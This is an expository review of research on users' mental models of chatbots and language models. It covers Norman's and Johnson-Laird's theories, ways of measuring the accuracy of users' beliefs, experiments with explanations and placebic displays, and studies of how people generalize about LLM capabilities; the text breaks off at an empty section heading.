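# Users' mental models of language models, and how interfaces shape them

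## What a mental model of a chatbot is and how its accuracy is measured

A mental model is a person's internal picture of a system, which the person uses to explain what the system did and predict what it will do next. Psychologists began studying mental models closely in the early 1980s, on subjects ranging from electric circuits to home heating, and researchers in human-computer interaction (the study of how people use computers) soon took up the idea. In recent years, these researchers have applied it to AI systems, including chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A chatbot replies to requests in ordinary language and runs on a language model, a system that developers train on very large amounts of text.

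A person who asks a chatbot about a rash or a rental contract has some idea, often a vague one, of whether it can answer well, what information it has about them and why it answers as it does. These ideas affect how much the person relies on the reply. Designers try to improve them with explanations, warnings, confidence labels and, recently, displays of measurements from inside the language model. Such a display may correct the user's mental model, or it may replace one error with another that the user holds more confidently. Telling these outcomes apart requires a definition of a mental model and a way to score its accuracy.

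### Johnson-Laird and Norman

The Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that the mind builds small-scale models of reality and runs them faster than events unfold, so that the results can guide a decision. *Reasoning about possibilities* recounts his example, Kelvin's tide predictor. This machine of cranks and geared shafts only had to give the right output for a given input, and it looked nothing like the earth, the moon or the sea.

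Philip Johnson-Laird, whose 1983 book *Mental Models* challenged the view that people reason by the rules of logic, held that a model resembles its subject more closely, with its parts related to one another in the same way as the parts of the situation. *Differences between Spatial and Visual Mental Representations* illustrates this with a puzzle in which A is left of B, and B is right of C. A reader might picture the row A, C, B and conclude that A is left of C. That conclusion does not follow, because the row C, A, B also fits the facts. Johnson-Laird's theory predicts that such errors are common, because each model represents one possibility and, as *What are mental models?*, a summary of the theory, notes, people tend to overlook the others. A chatbot user who gets a wrong date may similarly imagine an out-of-date source and never consider that there was no source.

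Johnson-Laird mostly studied the temporary mental models that people build while solving a problem. Gentner (2002), in *Mental Models, Psychology of*, contrasts this with research on the lasting knowledge that people bring to a familiar device. A regular user's mental model of a chatbot is mainly of this second kind.

Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist who worked on the design of everyday machines, added the question of where a user's mental model comes from. *Cognitive Engineering* (Norman, 1986) distinguishes the designer's conception of the system, called the Design Model, from the user's, called the User's Model. The user builds the User's Model only from the System Image, which is everything the user can see and handle, including knobs, displays, manuals and error messages.

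Norman's own refrigerator shows how this goes wrong. Its two controls were labelled "freezer" and "fresh food", which suggested that each one set the temperature of its own compartment, but the controls interacted. Norman suspected that one control set a single thermostat and the other divided the cold air between the compartments. Each change took 24 hours to settle, so it was nearly impossible to find out how the controls worked by trial and error.

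### Functional and structural models

A functional mental model describes what a system does when someone uses it in a given way, while a structural mental model describes how the system works inside. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) apply this distinction to AI writing assistants in *From Use to Oversight*. In their account, a structural model includes knowledge of how to use the system as well as how it works.

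A larger mental model is not necessarily a better one, as home heating suggests. Gentner describes interviews in which the anthropologist Willett Kempton found two beliefs about thermostats. Some people thought the dial worked like a valve, with a higher setting making the furnace work harder. Others thought it set a threshold at which the furnace, running at a constant rate, switches off. The threshold belief is correct for most household systems. Records from real homes showed both patterns, with some families changing the setting twice a day and others pushing it far up and down, which wastes fuel. The valve belief is a false structural model. A person with no theory of furnaces would use the thermostat correctly if they knew only that the room reaches the temperature on the dial and that a higher setting doesn't heat the room faster.

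*Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, a report from the US National Academies, uses the word "surrogate" for a model that reproduces a system's behaviour perfectly but doesn't match its workings, and so can't explain that behaviour. Knowing how a system works can help when something unfamiliar happens. In an experiment that Gentner cites, people who had learned how a simulated device worked diagnosed its faults better than people who had learned only the procedure for operating it. Someone who knows that a chatbot sometimes invents references can check them without a theory of neural networks, though some knowledge of the mechanism may help in guessing where else it will invent things.

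Users' mental models do not always fit either type. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy, 2026) reviewed 88 studies of people's mental models of AI systems. Many of those studies assumed instead that people understand a system by analogy with another device or as a kind of person.

### The minimum about language models

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until its predictions match a very large body of text as closely as possible. They then adjust the weights further, using example conversations and human raters' preferences, so that the model produces helpful replies instead of just continuing the text. To answer a user, the software picks one token according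 to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The same question can produce different answers unless the software always picks the most likely token.

A model's context is the text available to it at any moment, including the conversation so far and any documents the product has fetched. It usually opens with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the company offering the chatbot writes in advance and the user normally does not see. The model's weights stay fixed during a conversation, but its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, change from word to word. Researchers can sometimes use simple classifiers called linear probes, or directions called trait vectors, to read properties from the activations, such as the user's apparent age or a flattering tone in the reply.

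In public discussion of chatbots, people often mistake one part of this account for the whole. Lin (2026) classifies the resulting errors in *Six misconceptions about large language models*. Each misconception blurs at least one of four distinctions: between pretraining and the finished product, between the range of answers a model could give and the one it gave, between different kinds of memory, and between competence at a task and agency.

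| Misconception | Lin's correction |
|---|---|
| Language models are just autocomplete | Developers do train them to predict the next token, but the finished product adds further training, tools and instructions |
| They produce the average of the internet | Pretraining yields a whole distribution of possible texts; blandness comes largely from prompts and settings that a company chose |
| They only memorise their training data | They reproduce some passages word for word and also recombine what they learned |
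| They remember everything about me, or nothing | Weights are fixed and context is limited, but a product may keep a separate store |
| Fine-tuning is a removable filter on a neutral core | It changes the same weights that hold knowledge and skill |
| They think like humans, or understand nothing | They perform many tasks well without human-like minds |

Lin finds several of these errors in academic publishers' AI policies, so they are not confined to novices. The taxonomy is conceptual and does not measure how many users hold each belief. Its last row also states one side of an open philosophical dispute, so a researcher who scored users against it would be treating that side as correct.

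### Capability, information and aims

A user can be right about one aspect of a chatbot and badly wrong about another, so it helps to consider separately what the chatbot can do, what information it has about the user, and what its answers are meant to achieve. The information about the user consists of what the user has typed, what the product has stored, and what the model can infer from either.

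A programmer may accurately predict which coding tasks an AI agent will complete and still misjudge which files it reads. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, describe a user who lists private files in a project's .gitignore, a file that keeps them out of the shared version of the code, and assumes that the agent cannot open them either. The user may then unknowingly send sensitive data to an outside company. Users can also be right about a system's abilities and the information it has, but wrong about its aims. For example, someone may know that a shopping assistant has their address and can compare prices accurately, but not know that its system prompt tells it to favour one brand.

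Researchers need a different way to establish the correct answer for each aspect. For capability, they can run the chatbot on a task many times and count the successes. For information, they can inspect the context and the stored records, though the model's inferences are harder to determine. Aims are the hardest to establish because the training objective, the system prompt and the observed behaviour may imply different aims, in which case there is no single correct answer to compare with the user's belief.

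### Why a chatbot is harder to model than a calculator

People misunderstand even calculators. The National Academies report describes learners who pressed the clear key several times when once was enough, and experienced users who disagreed about whether the machine calculates after a number, after the plus sign or only after the equals sign. But a calculator gives the same result for the same keys every time, so users can quickly test which of them is right.

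Hoefer (2025), in *Designing AI Systems for Mental Model Development*, names three properties that make this remedy unavailable. Answers vary, so a single success or failure is weak evidence about the next attempt. The system uses human language, which encourages people to attribute human qualities to it. And companies replace the underlying model without changing the interface. On the last point, Hoefer cites research on voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa, whose users learned early how little the assistants could do and did not test them again after they improved.

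Hoefer saw something similar in a trial of a calendar that turned spoken accounts of a day into entries. The software could generally follow long, rambling stories, but some of the 18 participants dictated one event at a time in short phrases, a habit they had formed with Siri or Zoom transcripts. The computer science students among them were the most cautious. People with less technical experience talked to it more as they would to a friend, and this worked. The small convenience sample is weak evidence about computer scientists in general, but it shows that some users applied a mental model from one product to another that it didn't fit.

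Hidden system prompts make this worse, because two chatbots that run on the same language model may behave differently if their prompts differ. In Norman's terms, the prompt is part of the system but absent from the System Image. His scheme also assumes that the designer understands the machine, but Hoefer points out that nobody has a complete conceptual model of a language model, so the interface has no finished Design Model to convey. Norman warned in 1986 that the task might be "undoable" for a general-purpose system with an unlimited range of users.

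### How researchers measure accuracy

The most direct method is to ask users about the system by interviewing them, having them think aloud while they work, or having them draw it on paper. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of the literature on explaining AI, describes structured interviews and probing questions during a task as the typical approach. Open methods can reveal ideas that no researcher would have put on a questionnaire, such as one calendar user's "friendly, helpful little guy in the computer". But people often cannot put what they know into words, as Gentner warns, and they may hold several incompatible models at once. In one study, novices gave quite different explanations for why a towel dries in the sun and why a puddle evaporates, and saw no connection between the two. Users may likewise treat a chatbot as a search engine when asking for facts and as a confidant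 when asking for advice, and an interview will tend to reveal whichever model the question brings to mind.

Prediction tasks avoid this reliance on words. The researcher shows users a request and asks what the chatbot will do with it. The pattern of errors can be as informative as the score. In research on electricity that Gentner describes, people who imagined current as flowing water predicted combinations of batteries better, while people who imagined it as a moving crowd predicted combinations of resistors better. A prediction task doesn't show why a user answered correctly, and it covers only the cases the researcher chose. A chatbot's results can also vary between runs. If it solves a problem in seven runs out of ten, the accurate forecast is a 70% chance of success, and a study that runs each problem once will mark some good forecasts as wrong.

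Other researchers infer people's mental models from what they do. *Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction* (2021) argues that researchers can learn about players' mental models from records of their play in a game against an AI, as well as from their conscious answers. Kempton used thermostat records for the same purpose. But performance also depends on skill and effort, so someone with an accurate mental model may still perform poorly.

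Users can rate how confident they are that an answer is right, or how strongly the chatbot shows some quality. Researchers can compare these ratings with an outcome, but the ratings don't show why users are confident. The newest method compares a user's rating with a measurement of the model's activations. For example, a user might rate a reply 2 out of 10 for flattery, while a measurement made with a trait vector is near the top of its range. Because either could be wrong, the difference counts as the user's error only if the measurement is accurate.

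These methods measure somewhat different things. Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy found that the choice among them depended more on the type of system and the habits of a research community than on any theory of mental models. Their paper proposes a half-day workshop on this problem at the 2027 Intelligent User Interfaces conference. One of the workshop's questions is whether results from different methods can be compared. Until that is settled, a finding that users "understand" a chatbot needs to specify which test was used.

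### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence ratings allow two different scores. Calibration is the match between how sure a person is and how often they are right, or between a rating and a measured value. Suppose a user reads ten answers from a chatbot and is 90% sure that each is correct. Six are. The calibration gap is the average confidence minus the share of correct answers:

90% − 60% = 30 percentage points

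The first user is overconfident. A second user who is 60% sure of each of the same ten answers has no gap between confidence and accuracy, because six of the ten are correct. But this user can't tell which four are wrong, and must either check all ten or risk relying on all ten unchecked.

The second user lacks discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, whatever the average level of confidence. It can be scored by pairing every right answer with every wrong one, which here gives 6 × 4 = 24 pairs. The score is the share of pairs in which the right answer got the higher rating, with a tie counting as half. The second user ties on every pair and scores 0.5, the same as guessing. A third user gives 95% to each right answer and 85% to each wrong one. This user's average confidence is 91%, which is 31 points above their accuracy and a slightly larger gap than the first user's,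 but they rank all 24 pairs correctly and score 1. If told to check the four answers they were least sure of, they would catch every error.

An average gap can also hide errors that cancel out. A fourth user is 90% sure of each of the six right answers and 15% sure of each of the four wrong ones. The average is again 60% and the gap is zero, but the user's confidence is 10 points too low on the right answers and 15 points too high on the wrong ones. For this reason, researchers often calculate the gap separately at each confidence level, then average the gaps, weighted by the number of answers at each level. For this user, that gives (6 × 10 + 4 × 15) / 10 = 12 points. Ten answers are far too few for a real study, because with six right out of ten, the chatbot's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

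The two scores matter for design because an interface can change one without changing the other. For example, a banner above every reply that warns of possible mistakes might lower every user's confidence by 30 points. That could close the first user's gap between confidence and accuracy without making that user any better at finding the mistakes. Studies of how people judge chatbot answers by their wording measure both scores for this reason.

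### From internal state to action

A display of what goes on inside a chatbot, such as a gauge of how flattering it is, depends on five stages in sequence: the language model's internal state, a reading of that state, the picture on the screen, the user's belief and the user's action. It can fail at any of these stages.

A gauge of flattery is faithful only if it measures something in the model's activations that corresponds to flattery and helps produce the flattering reply. A pattern that merely accompanies such replies does not show what drives the answer. Whether a language model has such a state at all can be a research question, unlike whether a refrigerator has a temperature.

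A probe's reading can be wrong even if the state it is meant to detect is there. A probe for flattery may respond to politeness instead, since the two often occur together, or it may work on the conversations its makers tested but fail on others.

To display the reading, a designer has to choose a name, a scale and a colour for it. A value of 0.3 might appear as a short green bar, which suggests a low value, though 0.3 could be high for this chatbot. Norman's refrigerator also failed in its labelling, which misled him even though the cooling worked.

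A person with an accurate mental model can still draw a false conclusion from it. Gentner recounts how operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant saw a high pressure reading for the reactor's coolant, concluded that there was too much coolant, and pumped large amounts of it away. The level was actually so low that the coolant was turning to steam, which had raised the pressure. Similarly, a chatbot user who sees a low score on a flattery gauge might conclude that the answer is true, even though the gauge does not measure truth.

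Action is a separate link because a correct belief may not change what the user does. The user may see that the chatbot is flattering them but have no control in the interface to change it, or may find that checking an answer takes longer than the answer is worth. An experiment that measures only people's beliefs about a chatbot does not test this last link.

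## What earlier experiments showed about explaining a system to its users

Well before chatbots became common, researchers tested explanations on recommender systems, software that picks songs, films or products to suit a user. Recommenders make good test cases because their builders know how they work, so researchers can check a user's account of the system against the facts. Users can also steer them, so researchers can test whether a better mental model leads to better control.

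### A radio station that listeners could correct

For *Tell Me More?* (2012), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues built an Internet radio service called AuPair. A listener started a station by naming an artist, then corrected it by rating songs, complaining that a song was too mellow, or adding rules such as a preference for garage rock. The 62 participants were between 18 and 35, and only one reported knowing any computer science.

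All participants received the same 15-minute tutorial on the controls. Thirty of them, chosen at random, also had a 15-minute lesson on how the software worked. They learned which acoustic features AuPair extracted from audio files, and how it found "similar" artists with tf-idf, a formula that gives more weight to words that are common in descriptions of one artist and rare elsewhere. The extra lesson was meant to add a structural model to the functional one. It was also useful in practice, because a specific word such as "Merseybeat" steers the station better than a broad one such as "oldies".

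To score the soundness of people's mental models, meaning their accuracy, the researchers asked six multiple-choice questions. Each described a goal, such as hearing more artists like the Beatles, and asked which of four actions would best achieve it. Participants also reported how many options they could rule out, which gave each answer a confidence weight from 1 to 4. A right answer added its weight to the score and a wrong one subtracted it, so scores ran from −24 to +24. Someone with four right answers at weight 3 and two wrong ones at weight 2 would get

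4 × 3 − 2 × 2 = 8

The people who had the extra lesson scored higher right after it, and again five days later, when they had used AuPair on their own. The result was nearly the same without the confidence weights. Neither group's average score changed significantly over the five days, so using the system did not teach people how it worked.

On the first day, people without the extra lesson rated their confidence in their own account of the system at 4.5 out of 7, compared with 5.6 for those who had it. By the fifth day the ratings were nearly equal, at 5.25 and 5.3, but the difference in knowledge remained.

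The evidence on control and satisfaction is weaker. Only the listener can judge a playlist, so Kulesza and colleagues asked people whether the result was worth the effort of adjusting the station and how satisfied they were with the music. Neither the extra lesson nor the final score predicted satisfaction. People whose scores rose most between the two tests were more likely to find the effort worthwhile, but this improvement explained only 7% of the variation. The link between improvement and satisfaction just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .053, against .05), although Kulesza and colleagues treat it as established in their conclusion.

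Among people who had the extra lesson, those who improved more also made more adjustments (a correlation of 0.39). There was no such link among the others. The researchers take this as a sign that better mental models helped people steer the system, but it could also mean that the lesson helped people learn from steering it. Of the 30 people who took the lesson, 22 ended the study more confident about handling unfamiliar software, compared with 16 of the other 32.

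### Soundness and completeness

A researcher gave the AuPair lesson in person, but a commercial product has to put its explanation on a screen, and its designers must decide how much to include and how far to simplify. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, separated these two choices. Soundness is the extent to which each part of an explanation is true of the system, so replacing the real calculation with a simpler one reduces it. Completeness is the extent to which the explanation covers the whole system, so it falls when only some of the real calculation is shown.

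The researchers' new recommender searched about 200,000 users of the music site Last.fm for the 15 whose listening best matched a participant's list of artists. It took more artists from those users' listening, then chose songs by combining the votes of 100 decision trees, each a series of tests on features such as tempo and loudness. Seventeen people with no background in computer science each heard up to eight songs, with one of four sets of explanations on paper. After each song, they said why they thought the system had picked it. Each participant's score was the number of correct statements minus the number of incorrect ones, converted to a scale from 0 to 10.

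| Soundness / completeness | Explanation of the song choice | Other material | Mental model scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| High / high | Sample of the real trees | 15 similar listeners, certainty, overview of the process | Three of the top four |
| Medium / medium | One simplified tree | 10 similar listeners, certainty | Mostly near the bottom |
| High / low | Sample of the real trees | 5 similar listeners | Among the worst |
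| Low / high | A rule using one feature | 15 similar listeners, certainty, overview of the process | Second-highest average |

The researchers had expected the medium version to work best, because the fullest one might overwhelm people. They concluded that completeness matters more than soundness, but with four or five people per version, this is a hypothesis. The scoring may also favour complete explanations, since people who receive more facts have more to repeat. However, people with the most complete versions also named fewer wrong features (4.6 each on average, against 6.3).

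Soundness still affected trust. The one-feature rule often gave loudness as the reason, which some people found implausible, and this group gave the three lowest trust ratings. They were right that their explanations were oversimplified but wrongly believed that important parts were missing.

The best participant scored only 8.4. Although all the participants had a full list of the recommender's inputs, every one of them at some point thought the recommender had information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice. One person had read the list several times before asking whether the computer considered lyrics. Only two people mentioned the certainty display, which might read "93% confident", and each mentioned it once. People with better mental models were, if anything, slightly less satisfied with the recommendations.

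The way an explanation presents detail may matter as much as the amount of detail. In *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, people who opened a detailed explanation step by step took in more than people given a summary, with a similar mental load. Showing all the detail at once did not consistently help people critique the system better than a summary did. Users preferred the summaries because they felt comfortable with them.

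### Displays that carried no information

If people can feel comfortable with an explanation that teaches them little, they might also accept one that teaches them nothing. In *Dice in the Black Box*, Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2017) asked 12 people to write about three recent events that had affected them emotionally. A gauge called the E-meter moved as they typed, and a caption described it as an algorithm's assessment of how positive or negative the writing was. The gauge actually moved at random with each word of more than four letters. Short words had no effect, so the gauge appeared to skip uninformative ones such as "the".

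People gave a mood meter a median accuracy rating of 5 out of 7, or "slightly accurate", although its needle moved at random. Many had tested it. One typed "father", saw the needle rise and concluded that the algorithm associated family with good things. When the reading did not fit, people made excuses for it, such as "I did not give it enough to work with". Three wrote as if the meter could detect their real mood regardless of what they typed. Their tests misled them, as tests of a calculator would not, because they were looking for confirmation and the random movements often provided it.

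Springer and colleagues call this study a small pilot. Four of the 12 participants were contacts of the researchers and tried versions still under revision, and nobody used a working meter for comparison. However, a related experiment on social media feeds had a similar result. In *The Illusion of Control* (2018), viewers were more satisfied with a feed that had control settings, whether or not the settings worked, and often blamed themselves when the results were not what they expected.

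A placebic explanation has the form of a reason but adds no information, yet it can still influence people. The term comes from a 1978 experiment in which the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues asked people at a library copier to let someone go first. For a five-page job, 60% agreed when they heard no reason, 94% when they heard that the person was in a rush, and 93% when the reason was only "because I have to make copies".

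Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested explanations in a diet app. Thirty people, all with a background in IT, planned meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. One group saw no explanations. A second saw placebic explanations, which gave no real information, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm". A third read that the algorithm used the details to calculate calorie needs and nutritional values, and saw the algorithm's level of certainty.

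| People out of 10 who... | No explanation | Placebic | Fuller |
|---|---|---|---|
| felt they understood how the algorithm processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Of the six people in the last column who felt they understood, four agreed strongly. Nobody in the placebic group did, so the fuller text may have had some extra effect. But the app was a mock-up with no working algorithm, so even the fuller explanations described a calculation that never took place, and the people who felt they understood it could not have been right. The groups are also too small for a precise comparison, and the task was low-stakes.

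Other experiments found that poor explanations lowered people's trust in a system. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated the accuracy of an image classifier whose explanations made little sense to humans. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, by Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, people judged whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, and fewer followed the AI when it gave plausible but unfaithful explanations than when it gave none. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, found that explaining the algorithm behind a working emotion detector raised some people's opinion of its accuracy and lowered others'.

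People may resist an empty explanation when they can judge the matter for themselves, as they can with a picture or a song. But the E-meter's users accepted one even though they were the best available judges of their own moods, so the ability to judge cannot fully explain the resistance.

### Whether expertise protects people

Kulesza's participants were novices. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) instead observed 11 data scientists and machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company. Each participant used one of two popular tools that chart how much each input, such as age, contributes to a model's predictions. The model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, and the researchers had planted six common problems for the participants to find. For example, they had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which produced a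 spike in the chart at that age.

On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, and any sign of suspicion or confusion counted as noticing. They rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Only four noticed the false ages. Another participant saw the spike and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Several trusted the tools partly because they were public and widely used.

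The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience and gave about half of them charts scrambled so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. The scrambling lowered people's confidence in the model, so they paid some attention to the content. But it did not significantly change how reasonable they found the explanations or how ready they thought the model was for use. Across both versions, about two-thirds rated the model as ready.

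Kaur and colleagues saw less of this over-trust among more experienced participants, so expertise seems to help somewhat, but the study had no novices for comparison. Its participants also knew machine learning better than they knew these tools, and the 11 professionals were only moderately familiar with them. People read one tool's charts more accurately than the other's.

### Understanding and the feeling of understanding

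A display can raise a user's understanding, the feeling of understanding, or both. The AuPair lesson raised both at first, while five days of use without it raised only the feeling of understanding. Questionnaires about satisfaction or trust cannot separate these outcomes. To do that, researchers need to have users predict what the system will do or try to make it do something.

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, show how much the choice of measure matters. In their experiment, 189 people picked the best ages for fictional Americans to start drawing Social Security, the US state pension. In ten practice rounds, everyone saw the right answer afterwards. A third saw only the answer, and a third also read a placebic explanation, such as that filing at 70 brings the most benefit in the long run. The rest read a reason they could reuse, such as that someone with a long lifespan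 should file later to get larger monthly payments. Ten more rounds followed without explanations.

In those rounds, people who had read usable reasons were wrong by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 for the placebic group and 2.87 for people with no explanation. The advantage over the placebic group was statistically clear, but the advantage over no explanation was clear only in the bonus pay people earned for accuracy. The two groups that received explanations were still equally satisfied with the AI agent. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), an earlier study by the same team, found a similar result with chess puzzles.

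Some ratings did follow performance. People who felt that the practice had prepared them well made fewer errors (a correlation of −0.39). But they answered after seeing their test results, so they may just have been reporting how they had done. Taking a test can also change how people rate their understanding. Shymanski and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rated their understanding of an AI system lower after taking a test on it.

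In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), adding text written by a language model to charts of an AI's decisions raised users' perceived understanding and trust, and the increase in trust was associated with the increase in perceived understanding. Either better understanding or more persuasive prose could explain this result. In the first study to show users a chatbot's own traits, trust rose but users' predictions did not improve.

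People who can predict a model's output do not necessarily make good decisions with it either. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2018) found that people could predict a model's output more easily when it used few inputs, but this did not make them more willing to follow its advice. Showing people the model's workings could even lead them to follow it when it was wrong, apparently because they had too much to take in. Researchers testing whether a display helps people decide when to rely on a system therefore have to include cases in which the system fails.

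### Limits on applying this to chatbots

Kulesza and colleagues wrote the AuPair lesson by listing every action a listener could take and describing how the recommender would respond to each. Nobody can make such a list for a chatbot, which accepts any request. Researchers also lack a complete account of the language model, as Hoefer noted, so they often cannot check whether an explanation of it is sound.

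In most of these experiments, researchers also wrote or chose the explanations in advance. A chatbot can produce its own, in the same fluent prose as its answers, and a user can ask follow-up questions. Asking them might expose an empty explanation or make it more convincing, and an experiment with fixed captions in a diet app can't show which. Satisfaction is also a poorer measure of quality for chatbots than for music recommenders, where the goal is a playlist the listener likes, because a patient may like a medical answer that is wrong.

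The placebo results probably carry over to language models more easily, because they depend less on how the system works. The E-meter needed only a moving needle and a caption, and a gauge of a chatbot's flattery would look much the same to users. Eiband and colleagues suggest that studies compare real explanations both with placebic ones and with no explanation. A study of the flattery gauge would then give some users a needle that moves at random.

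## Predicting what a chatbot can do from what it has already done

Chatbot users seldom get a lesson like the one in the AuPair study, so they mostly learn what a chatbot can do by trying it. They can try only a few requests and must guess about the rest. People make the same kind of guess about each other. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* gives the example of a friend who is finicky about grammar, whom you might also expect to be good at constructing sentences. The guess is riskier with a language model, which may solve a hard problem and then fail a similar but easier one.

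### The human generalization function

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, gave this kind of guess a formal definition. Suppose a person believes that a model f will answer question x correctly with probability b(x | f). The person then sees how f answers a different question, x′, and revises that belief to b(x | x′, f). The human generalization function is the rule that produces the revised belief. The change is

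Δ(x | x′, f) = b(x | x′, f) − b(x | f)

If someone gives a model a 60% chance of answering a metabolism question correctly, then lowers that to 45% after seeing it fail a chemistry question, Δ is −15 percentage points.

To measure these changes, Vafa and colleagues surveyed people on Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants. Each respondent estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered another question, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard tests of language models: MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on subjects such as law and mathematics, and BIG-Bench Hard, which has puzzles that its makers chose for their difficulty for models. The survey produced 18,972 judgements.

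For most random pairs of questions, seeing the chatbot's answer to the first didn't change anyone's belief about whether it could answer the second. People don't learn whether a chatbot can do arithmetic from its right answer about a television sitcom, for example. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to find pairs that were more likely to change beliefs. On a final set of 492 pairs, BERT separated those that changed beliefs from those that did not with a discrimination score of 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing. A baseline that used only whether the first answer was right scored 0.60. So people generalize in a fairly regular way, and failures affect them more than successes. BERT's average predicted probability of a change of belief was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

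These regular habits work better for predicting people's answers than language models' answers. In a small side study with chemistry questions and logic puzzles, respondents did not know whether each answer came from a human or an AI system. The more confident they were about a human's next answer, the more often it was right. For language models the relationship was less clear. One model, Llama-2 (70B), correctly answered a question about which positions the players on a soccer team had swapped, then failed a question with almost the same wording. People who had seen the first answer had become more confident that the second would be right.

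### Why a more capable model can do worse

Vafa and colleagues then compared people's expectations with the answers of eight models. Their score gives credit for confidence in right answers and for doubt about wrong ones:

score = b if the answer is right, and α × (1 − b) if it is wrong

α is the harm of a mistake relative to the value of a right answer. A person with a given α should use the model only when their confidence that it will be right is at least α / (1 + α), which is 50% for α = 1 and 99% for α = 99. The researchers rescaled the average score to between 0 and 1, with higher scores better.

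| Model | Use at 50% confidence | Use at 90% | Use at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, ranked first when the penalty for mistakes was small and last when it was largest. In the last column, wrong answers make up nearly the whole score, so 0.379 means that people were on average a little over 60% confident that GPT-4 would correctly answer questions it got wrong. Their confidence in Alpaca, a much weaker model, was only one or two percentage points lower on the questions it got wrong. The reversal in the ranking is therefore tentative, because this gap is small for an estimate from 500 sampled pairs, especially as the beliefs were BERT's predictions of what people would think.

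An example adapted from the paper shows that the mechanism behind it does not depend on those figures. Model A answers every arithmetic question correctly and nothing else. Model B answers every question on arithmetic and multivariable calculus correctly but fails at single-variable calculus. A user has ten questions of each of these three kinds, and each right answer is worth $1. After trying both models, the user rightly concludes that A can do only arithmetic but wrongly concludes that B can do all mathematics.

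| | Questions asked | Right | Wrong | Value if a mistake costs $0.50 | Value if it costs $9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 10 | 0 | $10 | $10 |
| Model B, as this user uses it | 30 | 20 | 10 | $15 | −$70 |
| Model B, with an accurate mental model | 20 | 20 | 0 | $20 | $20 |

Chatbot B correctly answers every question that chatbot A does, so it would score at least as high on any fixed test. But if a mistake costs more than $1, a user who switches from A to B loses money, because the user gives B questions that nobody would have given A, and B gets some of them wrong.

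*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) recounts an experiment with 758 consultants. Using a language model greatly improved their work on tasks within its abilities, but lowered their performance on one that was about as hard and lay beyond them. The experimenters called the uneven boundary between what the model could and could not do the "jagged frontier".

### Judging a model by what people find hard

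*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) proposes that people assume whatever is hard for a human is hard for an AI system, a habit it calls human projection. The researchers gave ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, 414 problems from an international school mathematics test. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for people, and its successes were unrelated to how hard people found each problem. Yet the 911 participants who predicted its results expected it to do worse on problems that people find hard. They also lowered their expectations more after it failed an easy problem, and raised them more after it solved a hard one.

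*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI agent that is good at one thing to be good at others, and keep expecting this after seeing evidence against it. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants overestimated how closely GPT-4o's decisions on a user's behalf would match an average person's.

Projection can also make people trust a good system too little. In a field experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents useless answers from Dewey, a parenting chatbot that is usually accurate. Some were errors a human might make, such as advising on where to install a car seat when the question was which brand to buy. Others were equally useless but stranger. Afterwards, 49% of the parents who saw humanlike errors chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 39% of those who saw strange ones.

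A later experiment did not find that mistakes on easy tasks discourage people from using an AI tool more than mistakes on hard ones. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, had 577 American adults watch an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a $0.50 reward if it produced the right diagram. Average bids fell from $0.27 after one error to $0.21 after five. Bids averaged $0.23 among people who had seen it fail on easy diagrams and $0.25 among those who had seen it fail on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

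Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept an odd pattern of failure if they can see it clearly. Their participants saw the diagrams in order of difficulty and then a summary of the results, while Dreyfuss and Raux's participants saw a single result. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the experiment did not vary how clear the pattern was. The bids also varied less than the success rates people saw. A person who expected the success rate they had just seen to continue would bid $0.45 after one error and $0.25 after five. Participants had to write the prompts themselves, so doubts about their own prompts may explain some of the shortfall.

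### Whether newer models are easier to predict

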